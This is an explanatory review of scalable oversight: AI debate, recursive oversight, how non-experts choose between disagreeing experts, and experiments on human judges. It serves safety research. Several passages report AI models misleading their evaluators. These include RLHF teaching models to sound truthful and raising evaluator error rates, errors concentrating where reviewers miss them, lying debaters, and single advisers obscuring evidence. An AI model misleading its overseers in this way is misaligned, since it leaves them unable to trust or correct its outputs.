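# Can human judges evaluate AI arguments they lack the expertise to check, and can they tell when they are out of their depth?

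## What do debate and recursive oversight ask of a human judge?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, who may know far less than either, picks the winner. Another family of methods, recursive oversight, splits a hard question into smaller and smaller subquestions until a person can answer each one. Researchers at OpenAI published early versions of both in 2018. Both ultimately rely on human judgement, so what they can achieve depends on what people can judge.

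### Why people's verdicts train AI systems

Developers rely on human judgement because most useful tasks have no automatic measure of success (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*). A program can learn Go from wins and losses because the rules determine who won, but medical advice and transit system design have no comparable test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train models on human judgement, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

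RLHF works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, describes a case where they cannot, in which a model writes code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Their verdicts will still shape the model. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach models merely to sound truthful. Wen and colleagues (2024) measured an effect of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. After RLHF on programming tasks, the error rate of the people evaluating the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

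All of this can happen without any intention to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) note in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system that learns from approval may learn no standard of truth other than which answers people approve of. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation also concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

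### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) begins with tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so a second AI system has to point it out. But the supposed flaw may be spurious, in which case someone has to point that out too, and so on. In debate, this exchange continues until the judge has enough information to decide.

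1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each trains to win as often as it can.

The two debaters can be copies of one system that trains by debating itself, much as Go programs reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. The original rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Experimenters usually assign one side the wrong answer instead, to see whether the debater with the correct answer wins.

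The debate method depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater who lies will lose to one who exposes the lie, and training will push both towards honesty. They say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

Their theoretical case for optimism comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Replace the judge with an algorithm H that can make only quick checks, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the class of questions known as P. If one AI system proposes an answer x to a question q and H merely checks it, the reachable questions are those of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which is the class NP. Now add an opponent. Alice's x has to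 survive every reply y that Bob might make:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. Unlike H, a person may make errors when applying the checks.

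To test whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the adviser and decides whether to believe them. Consultancy was designed as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person evaluates a system that knows more than they do and nobody else is there to challenge it.

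### How a dispute narrows to a leaf question

A debate can stay short because the debaters follow a single line of disagreement. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes, and a small example shows how it works. Alice claims that there are 12 primes below 32, but there are actually 11. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her figures have to add up to 12. She gives 6 below 16, which is correct, and 6 from 16 to 31, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second figure. Alice divides that half into 3 primes from 16 to 23 and 3 from 24 to 31, and Bob challenges the count for 24 to 31. She gives 1 for 24 to 27 and 2 for 28 to 31, and Bob picks 24 to 27. Two more divisions commit her to the claim that 27 is prime. The judge divides 27 by 3, sees that the claim is false, and rules against Alice.

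The judge has done some addition and one division. For a range of about a billion numbers, halving the range thirty times would be enough. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge.

A leaf question is a subquestion that nobody splits further and that the judge must answer directly, such as "Is 27 prime?" Recursive oversight reaches leaf questions differently from debate. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person facing a hard question picks useful subquestions, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. The system then trains on the results, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. It answers at random at first, so the process can start only because the person can answer some questions without help. When the material is too long to read, Christiano and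 colleagues hope to keep dividing questions until each depends on isolated facts. Their experiments used a hand-coded algorithm instead of a person, and they acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can break up real questions this way.

Recursive reward modelling, proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018), uses AI assistants to help a person evaluate other AI systems. For example, a user judging a novel-writing system would rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar, having already trained them on those easier tasks with their own feedback. The first system in the chain learns from an unassisted person. Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to a proof by induction, provided errors stay bounded from one level to the next, but they leave open whether errors accumulate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*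 (2026) treats all three methods as ways of amplifying the signal from human judgement, and none of them creates a signal where human judgement provides none.

### What the judge must still be able to do

Judges have to understand the question being debated. Irving and Askell describe a small trial at OpenAI in which the judge did not. Two people who knew theoretical computer science debated before a layperson whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal, and one of them was lying. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second trial, on another question, the experimenters let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. The trials were informal and far too few to yield an error rate.

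Judges also need at least some facts that they can look up, or recognise as true on seeing them. Irving and Askell imagine a debate about a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. Each side can assert heads or tails for as long as it likes, and the judge learns nothing. A person can also carry out a check incorrectly, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) counts the rate of such mistakes separately from the rate at which a check passes a false claim.

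Finally, the judge has to recognise a flaw once a debater has exposed it. This can be possible even when the vocabulary is unfamiliar. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never met, which narrows to a single inference about "functors" and "adjoints". If both debaters accept the premises, a judge with basic mathematical training can see whether the conclusion follows without knowing what either word means. Irving and colleagues are uneasy about this and expect readers to be too. A debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. Much expert reasoning also uses concepts in ways that nobody can formalise, so the judge has no mechanical procedure to follow. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the proposal, concedes that people might not make good judgements about even the simplest disputed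 facts the debaters can reach.

### Four ways to fall short

A judge can fail at a leaf question for different reasons, as the earlier claim that 27 is prime illustrates. A judge who hears the arguments but never sees the number has an information gap, which showing them the number closes. A judge who sees the number but has never learned what "prime" means has an expertise gap, and more evidence will not help until someone teaches them the concept. If the number had forty digits and the judge had one minute, the problem would be time. Finally, a judge who believes that the primes are the odd numbers has unrecognised ignorance, and will confidently award the debate to Alice because 27 is odd.

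Researchers do not always distinguish information gaps from expertise gaps. Michael and colleagues write of an "expertise gap" between their judges and debaters, but they created it by hiding a short story from the judges and letting the debaters quote from it, which makes it an information gap by the definitions used here. They note that with unlimited rounds the debaters could reveal the whole story and close the gap. Quoting from a textbook helps a judge much less if the judge cannot read the notation. A good result with hidden stories is therefore weak evidence about judges who lack the concepts.

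Unrecognised ignorance differs from the other three because it keeps judges from using the remedies. Judges who know that they cannot tell may abstain, take longer or call in a specialist, but the judge who thinks that odd numbers are prime has no reason to do any of these. Irving and Askell call giving up on some questions "our most powerful intervention", and suggest training judges to understand their own areas of uncertainty as one way to achieve it. Irving and colleagues likewise say that honest ignorance is fine, while successful lies could be disastrous.

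The opponent in a debate does offer the judge some protection here. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, a judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali seems the obvious choice until Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and that seems to settle the question until Bob mentions the expedited passport service. The argument ends when a debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide, because the judge may have overlooked something.

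That is reassuring in the passport example, because anyone can understand the point on hearing it, but it offers less protection in the prime number example. Bob explains that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, and Alice replies that he has the definition wrong. The judge must then decide which of them knows what a prime is, which is again a question about mathematics. A dictionary would settle it, but for a claim at the edge of a specialised field there may be nothing so simple to consult.

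### The threshold conjecture

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when a debater exposes the bias, or who can check facts but does not know where to look, would reach better verdicts than they could alone. A judge who welcomes whatever confirms their opinions would reach worse ones, because debaters train on the judge's verdicts and would learn to supply the confirmation. If they are right, debate should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it.

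They call the idea "only intuition" and raise several doubts about it. The region between clear success and clear failure could be very wide. The threshold could also vary so much from question to question that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Even if the threshold exists, they do not know which side of it people are on.

Later experiments differ on how a judge's ability affects what it gains from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped people on unfamiliar scientific topics but gave weaker AI judges no comparable benefit in most settings, although they report that the capability gap between judge and debaters was larger for the people than for several of those AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that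 extra rounds helped a deliberately weakened AI judge more than a standard one, which is hard to reconcile with a simple threshold of judge ability. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did better when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. A single scale of judge ability may be too crude to explain these results.

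### Testing judges with sandwiching

In all such experiments, the judge must not know the answer, but someone else must, so that researchers can check the verdict. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design that meets both conditions, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group then tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help.

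*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in more detail. In its example, non-clinicians try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or the medical literature. In an inner loop, they keep adjusting the model or the way they question it until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts mark the result only after that. An outer loop repeats the exercise with revised methods, aiming for one that lets non-experts succeed at the first attempt, with no marking to learn from. Because the non-experts decide when to stop, the design can expose unrecognised ignorance as well as error when the experts find that they were wrong to be satisfied.

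Bowman and colleagues' own first experiment was looser, in that participants could only chat with a fixed model and existing answer keys stood in for the experts. One task used specialised exam questions, which come close to a true expertise gap. The other gave people five minutes for questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they lacked time rather than expertise. The experiment needed participants who performed worse than the model, so the researchers excluded one person from each group of five who had beaten the model's best result unaided.

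Sandwiching needs experts to grade the results, but the research is motivated by cases where no expert is good enough to do so. Cotra's working assumption is that methods that succeed across several fields, and for people at several skill levels, have no particular reason to stop working when a model goes from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. She adds the condition that the tools helping the non-experts must not draw on the experts' knowledge.

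## How can a non-expert choose between experts who disagree?

A debate judge who cannot check the debaters' claims is much like a patient with two conflicting diagnoses, or a juror hearing two scientists contradict each other. Plato asked how someone could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Philosophers still disagree about the answer, but courts already ask lay people to decide between opposing experts.

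### The novice and the two experts

John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) defends trust in experts but offers little help when they disagree. Hardwig believes in relativity without being able to follow the physics behind it, and he considers this rational because he has good reason to think that physicists have good reasons. But people who cannot follow an expert's reasons will also struggle to tell whether the expert is genuine, and their questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. They can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether those objections are good. Hardwig grants that when the best experts disagree, lay people have no method for choosing between them. They can suspend belief or settle on an answer for reasons that he admits are not rational.

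Alvin Goldman (2001) tries to do better in *Experts*. He imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and who lacks the time, money or ability to become an expert before deciding. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or does not trust their opinion enough to use it. Goldman therefore assumes that novices know they are novices. A judge who did not recognise their own ignorance would side with whichever expert shared their mistake.

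Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot establish whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice has never learned, but others are easy to understand, such as the claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people could confirm that today, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe could do so by looking up. Debate is meant to make esoteric claims exoteric in a similar way, through argument. The earlier dispute over the number of primes below 32, for example, ended with the exoteric question of whether 3 divides 27. Goldman expects much of an expert's case to stay esoteric, including how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

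### Evidence about the experts

A novice who cannot judge the claims may still be able to judge the people making them. Goldman lists five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the two by "meta-experts", including the credentials they have earned
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

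He suggests that track records may be the best of these. People who can't repair an air conditioner can still see whether it works afterward, and a technician who keeps finding the right remedy among thousands of possible ones is unlikely to be guessing. But jurors can't look up a witness's record, and success is not always visible. Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that when new brake pads work well, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

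Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can use that difference without knowing any pharmacology. Comparing interests helps less when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias.

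Counting the experts on each side seems simpler still, but Goldman shows that it can mislead. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H. How far this should move the novice depends on a ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply that figure by another ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X believes it and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X believes it and H is false)

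If X is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the first ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a novice who began at even odds should now put the probability of H at 80%. If Y is equally reliable and makes mistakes independently, the second ratio is also 4 and the probability rises to about 94%. If Y believes whatever X believes, the second ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether X is right or wrong. Adding more such followers would not change the probability.

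Y's agreement with X counts only if Y had some chance of catching an error that X missed. Y might have run a separate experiment, or considered objections that X overlooked. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions always holds. Even a follower gives the novice some evidence about X if the follower chose X carefully. Credentials raise the same problem of dependence, because Goldman treats them as a kind of recorded agreement. Established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered what those members regard as its basic methods and facts.

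### When winning an argument is a sign of knowledge

Debate relies most on the remaining source, the arguments themselves. Goldman thinks novices can use them in two ways. If novices can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, the argument justifies the conclusion directly. If they can't, they may still notice that one expert answers every point while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and distinguishes it from debating skill. The novice infers that the expert who is doing better probably knows more, and is therefore probably right.

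Both steps can fail. Goldman himself calls the inference inconclusive, and he trusts quick, smooth answers even less, since a well-coached witness can produce them. His novice can't check the rebuttals and can only notice that they were made. An expert may leave a point unanswered because there is no answer or because the answer would take an hour to explain. An opponent who knows much less can respond to every point with something that sounds relevant.

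Skill in rebuttal is therefore the best evidence of knowledge when a reply is hard to produce without that knowledge. Polish alone would not enable an expert to correctly predict what the other side's data will show, or to get an opponent to genuinely concede a point. When a false reply takes no more effort than a true one and the audience cannot tell them apart, successful rebuttals show only that the speaker is good at rebuttal. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. That is probably too strong, and he supports it with examples such as the climate debate without measuring how often it happens. But knowledge is hardest to tell from debating skill in long-running public disputes, where both sides have had years to prepare.

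### Can lay people apply these tests?

Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can work out whom to believe on many scientific questions. They can rank people by expertise, from those with no scientific training, to scientists in other fields, to leaders in the relevant field. They can also look for conflicts of interest, quotations taken out of context, and researchers who announce results to the press but avoid peer review.

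Non-experts can also watch how people argue. Anderson imagines a denier of evolution who says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of them, running from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A reader can see that this is not an answer without knowing any palaeontology. Anderson calls such behaviour dialogic irrationality.

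Anderson applies her criteria to global warming and finds the information she needs through the first results of a web search. They lead to a 2004 survey of research papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She thinks the public is able to judge but often not disposed to. She attributes public doubt about global warming to irresponsible media, politically segregated social circles and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings offend one's values.

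Anderson's approach is convincing where there is a large scientific consensus and a few dissenters who won't engage with it. It offers less to a judge facing an open question, because she advises suspending judgement until a consensus forms, much as Hardwig does. The test for dialogic irrationality is also easy to pass. In her variation on the fossil example, the denier replies that two of the supposed whale ancestors were reptiles. The reply is false, but it has the form of a rational response, and a reader would need to know some palaeontology to reject it. An AI debater trained to win would soon learn to give replies at least as good as the denier's.

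Levy accepts that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's distinguish good experts from bad ones, but objects that applying them in a contested case takes expertise. For example, dissenters often concede that most experts disagree with them but dispute how the agreement arose. Climate sceptics regularly attribute it to groupthink. Since all scientists rely heavily on colleagues, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another to judge that claim. Credentials don't settle the matter either, since Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the industry-backed sceptics. Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the criteria help only those whose trust was well placed to begin with.

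Levy compares the novice to a trespasser, Nathan Ballantyne's term in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) for an expert who passes judgement on a field in which they lack the relevant evidence or skills. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and accused the medical establishment of fraud when its studies found otherwise. Levy sees little hope for people with no scientific training if Pauling could go so wrong in a subject close to his own. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that this does not justify trespassing unless they also have a good sense of how far to defer and to whom.

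Ballantyne mentions in passing that recognising a contradiction may not require knowledge of the subject. Socrates, for example, exposed overconfident Athenians by drawing contradictions out of them. This is encouraging for debate, since an opponent can search for contradictions and show them to the judge. But it helps only if the false position contains a contradiction and the judge understands the terms well enough to see it.

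### Trial judges as gatekeepers

Before a US jury hears scientific testimony, a trial judge may have to decide whether to admit it. Many courts long followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientific community generally accepted its basis. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to assess the reliability of the science themselves. It suggested several questions for them to consider:

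- Can anyone test the theory and potentially show it to be false?
- Has it been through peer review?
- What is the technique's known or potential error rate, and do any standards control its use?
- Does the scientific community generally accept it?

In its ruling, the Court said to look only at "principles and methodology" and not at the expert's conclusions, according to an account from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank. Similarly, a judge in a debate on a hard question has to assess the reasoning without already knowing the answer.

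As Goldman notes, peer review and general acceptance both bring in the opinions of other experts. A trial judge has to understand something about scientific method, however, to use the criteria of falsifiability and error rate. *Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges about the criteria. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, whichever rule their state followed. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate. The judges gave the most weight to general acceptance, which lets them rely on other people's expertise.

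Explaining a concept to a researcher is harder than using it with a case file to hand, so these percentages could understate what the judges can do in practice. But judges also did poorly in experiments that asked them to decide whether to admit evidence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews thirty years of such work. In one experiment, she and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a flaw, such as a missing control group. The study's quality did not affect their decisions. In another experiment, judges were likely to admit the results of an intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable.

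### Cross-examination and opposing experts

The Supreme Court expected cross-examination and testimony from the other side to be jurors' main protections if a trial judge admitted bad science. Both depend on someone noticing the flaw. When Kovera and her colleagues gave attorneys the same materials as the judges, 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, regardless of the study's quality. The attorneys' plans for cross-examination rarely mentioned the flaws the researchers had planted, and the attorneys attacked the design of the good study as often as that of the bad ones.

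Even well-informed cross-examination helps jurors only some of the time. In mock-jury experiments, people read or watch a simulated trial, and the researchers vary the quality of the evidence so that they know which testimony deserves belief. Cross-examination that drew on scientific knowledge helped mock jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group, but not that a measure failed to capture what it was supposed to or that a psychological test was unreliable. A plausible reason is that people can see why a control group matters as soon as someone explains it, while the other flaws take more background to understand.

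The results for opposing experts are worse. *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) used written trial transcripts in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some transcripts had no opposing expert, some had one who gave standard testimony, and some had one who criticised the defence expert's methods. An opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at recognising the flaws.

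Researchers on eyewitness testimony have found much the same. An expert who explains why eyewitnesses make mistakes can increase jurors' scepticism of all eyewitnesses or their sensitivity to which ones are unreliable. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* describes a review of 12 studies from before 1995, in 10 of which expert testimony increased scepticism. Only two of the eight studies that could measure sensitivity found that it increased. A debate judge needs sensitivity, because doubting both debaters equally doesn't help the judge tell which answer is right.

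Some exceptions suggest that an opponent can help by showing jurors the specific flaws in the research. In one experiment that Kovera describes, an opposing expert succeeded with a visual demonstration of a study's flaws and how they undermined its conclusions. In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), mock jurors heard one expert with strong research and one with weak research. Everyone heard a cross-examination about matters such as credentials, and half also heard one that exposed the flaws in the weak research. Individuals who heard both reached more accurate verdicts, meaning verdicts in line with the stronger science.

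When the mock jurors deliberated in groups, the more those who already favoured the stronger science talked about matters such as credentials, the more likely their group was to agree with them. Such arguments can persuade people who would not follow a discussion of research methods. But they do so without addressing the science, so they help only when the people making them already favour the stronger science.

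AI debate should improve on these trials, since a capable AI opponent might find a study's flaw every time, whereas many of the attorneys in Kovera's research did not know what was wrong with it. But the jurors' difficulty would remain, because several of them heard a competent criticism and still could not use it.

### When both experts are copies of one model

In the original debate proposal, the two debaters can be copies of the same AI system. Goldman's novice chooses between experts by looking for differences between them, but copies have very few.

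Two copies of the same model have identical credentials, since any test result applies to both. They also have the same interests if each was trained to win debates, which gives the judge a reason to discount what both say but no reason to prefer either. Their shared track record can help the judge decide whether the model is worth consulting on the subject at all, but not which copy to believe. A record of how often debate winners were right on similar questions, once the answers became known, would be more useful.

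Asking more copies of the same model is much like asking Goldman's devoted followers, who agree with their leader whatever he says. A second copy's agreement can still provide a little evidence that the first didn't make a chance mistake, because a model's answers usually vary somewhat from one run to the next. But it provides no evidence against a systematic error that every copy acquired in training. Human experts or a differently trained model could add more evidence, to the extent that they make different mistakes.

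The judge still has the arguments to go on. Any exoteric statement in them is as useful as before, because the judge can check it regardless of who made it. But dialectical superiority needs a new justification, because both debaters know the same things and the judge can no longer infer that the more successful one knows more. Equal ability also removes Levy's worry that a polished speaker will look better than the real expert. If one copy consistently argues better across repeated debates, with the speaking order and other conditions equal, the most likely explanation is that its answer is easier to defend to this judge.

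Whether the debater who performs better is also right depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Where that claim holds, the better performance points to the truth, even if the judge can't follow every step. But when the false answer is simple and the true one needs concepts the judge has never learned, the debater defending the false answer may perform better, even if the two are equally skilled.

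## Do judges without expertise decide better after hearing a debate?

Experiments on debate compare how often judges pick the right answer after a debate with how often they do so before it, or after hearing a single adviser. In several experiments with people, judges were right more often after a debate. But the experiments differ in what the judges lacked, and the evidence for debate is weaker when the judges' situation is closer to a real expertise gap.

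### Stories hidden from the judge

The first trials found no benefit from debate. In *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people opposing arguments about hard questions on short stories. A follow-up with two turns found no benefit either. Carro and colleagues, reviewing this work, point out that the debates were short.

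Michael and colleagues let the exchange run for as long as the judge wanted, and got a better result. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Most people had got these questions wrong after 45 seconds with the text, but everyone with unlimited time had got them right. Only the debaters could read the story. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were verbatim.

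After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The scoring rule was:

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times they asked for another round. Judges score best on average by reporting what they believe. Another round makes up for its penalty if it raises their confidence in the right answer from 80% to about 83%.

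Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. In 91% of debates, the judge started within five percentage points of even odds, so nearly all of the judges' accuracy in debates came from what the debaters told them. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy partway through the study.

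Judges made mistakes for different reasons in debate and consultancy. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. In consultancy, 52% of errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expected more skilled advisers to make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, the two methods were equally accurate. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving to produce a difference.

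In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges reached 88% accuracy after debates between language models. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. When judges had a single adviser instead, stronger advisers won more agreement but made judges less accurate. The researchers also swapped which debater defended which answer, so that a preference for the first speaker could not decide the result.

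These are debate's best results with human judges, but the judges lacked information because they couldn't read the story, and verified quotations make that gap easier to close. Judges can trust a verified quotation without trusting the debater, and anyone who reads English can understand it. Debaters cannot invent passages, and if one picks a misleading passage, the opponent can quote the next sentence.

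*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides some direct evidence that hiding the text matters. Debate's advantage on these stories shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that debaters were partly helping the judge to find evidence rather than to assess it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on many tasks. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge model for its own answer.

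### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Judges often have opinions before a debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing research the experimenters had given them, and the judge could question either one. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for an assigned verdict.

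The judges completed 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was under 5 points, too small to rule out chance.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, raised the sceptics' accuracy by five points but lowered the mainstream group's by more than seven. About half of debate's advantage over consultancy in the mainstream group therefore comes from consultancy making those judges less accurate.

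In a consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser, the adviser could move judges toward the right answer or away from it. When judges began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, 75% changed their minds. When they began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept it. In a debate, someone always defends the answer the judge already holds. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates.

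Three in ten verdicts in this experiment were wrong, even though the conditions favored the judges. They could understand the claims, were right well over half the time before hearing any arguments, and mainly lacked familiarity with the research. The debaters also relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on emotional appeals, so the result is weak evidence about debates that exploit a judge's biases, the subject of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

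### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people were less likely to have firm opinions. They took ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In the true version, the government banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. In the false version, it funded exploratory research and then concluded that the technology was not viable.

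Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement, read a debate about it and chose again. They were told not to look anything up and had no verified quotations to rely on, so if one debater brought up Concorde's first commercial flights and the other denied that any such aircraft worked reliably, they had to decide which debater to believe.

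The researchers analysed verdicts from 507 people in five conditions, but their main result comes from the 92 who read a debate alone and then answered the question it addressed. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their confidence rose.

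The improvement is encouraging, but the low starting point makes it look more impressive than it is. Participants chose between two statements, so their initial accuracy of 41.3% was worse than guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to hold a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and wrote the false statements to fit those beliefs. People with a false belief improved from 20% to 44% and account for 11 of the 15 additional correct answers, but more than half of them still chose the wrong statement after the debate. Those who began with a true belief improved from 62% to 70%.

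Balancing the beliefs let the researchers see whether debate moved people towards the truth or away from it. It also means 57.6% is not an estimate of how the public would perform. If three quarters of the participants had started with a true belief, the same success rates would have given an overall accuracy of 64%.

The final figure of 57.6% is also close to chance. With 92 people, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The nine-point difference from the consultancy group's final score could easily be random variation, and that group had started ten points higher.

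Carro and colleagues' other conditions somewhat strengthen the case for debate. Two more groups read debates before discussing them with others. Before the discussions began, accuracy had risen from 52% to 63% in one group and from 50% to 54% in the other, though neither rise was statistically significant on its own. Combining these groups with the main group gives about 320 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This gain is smaller than the headline figure, but the larger sample puts the judges more clearly above chance. Combining several judges' votes also helped.

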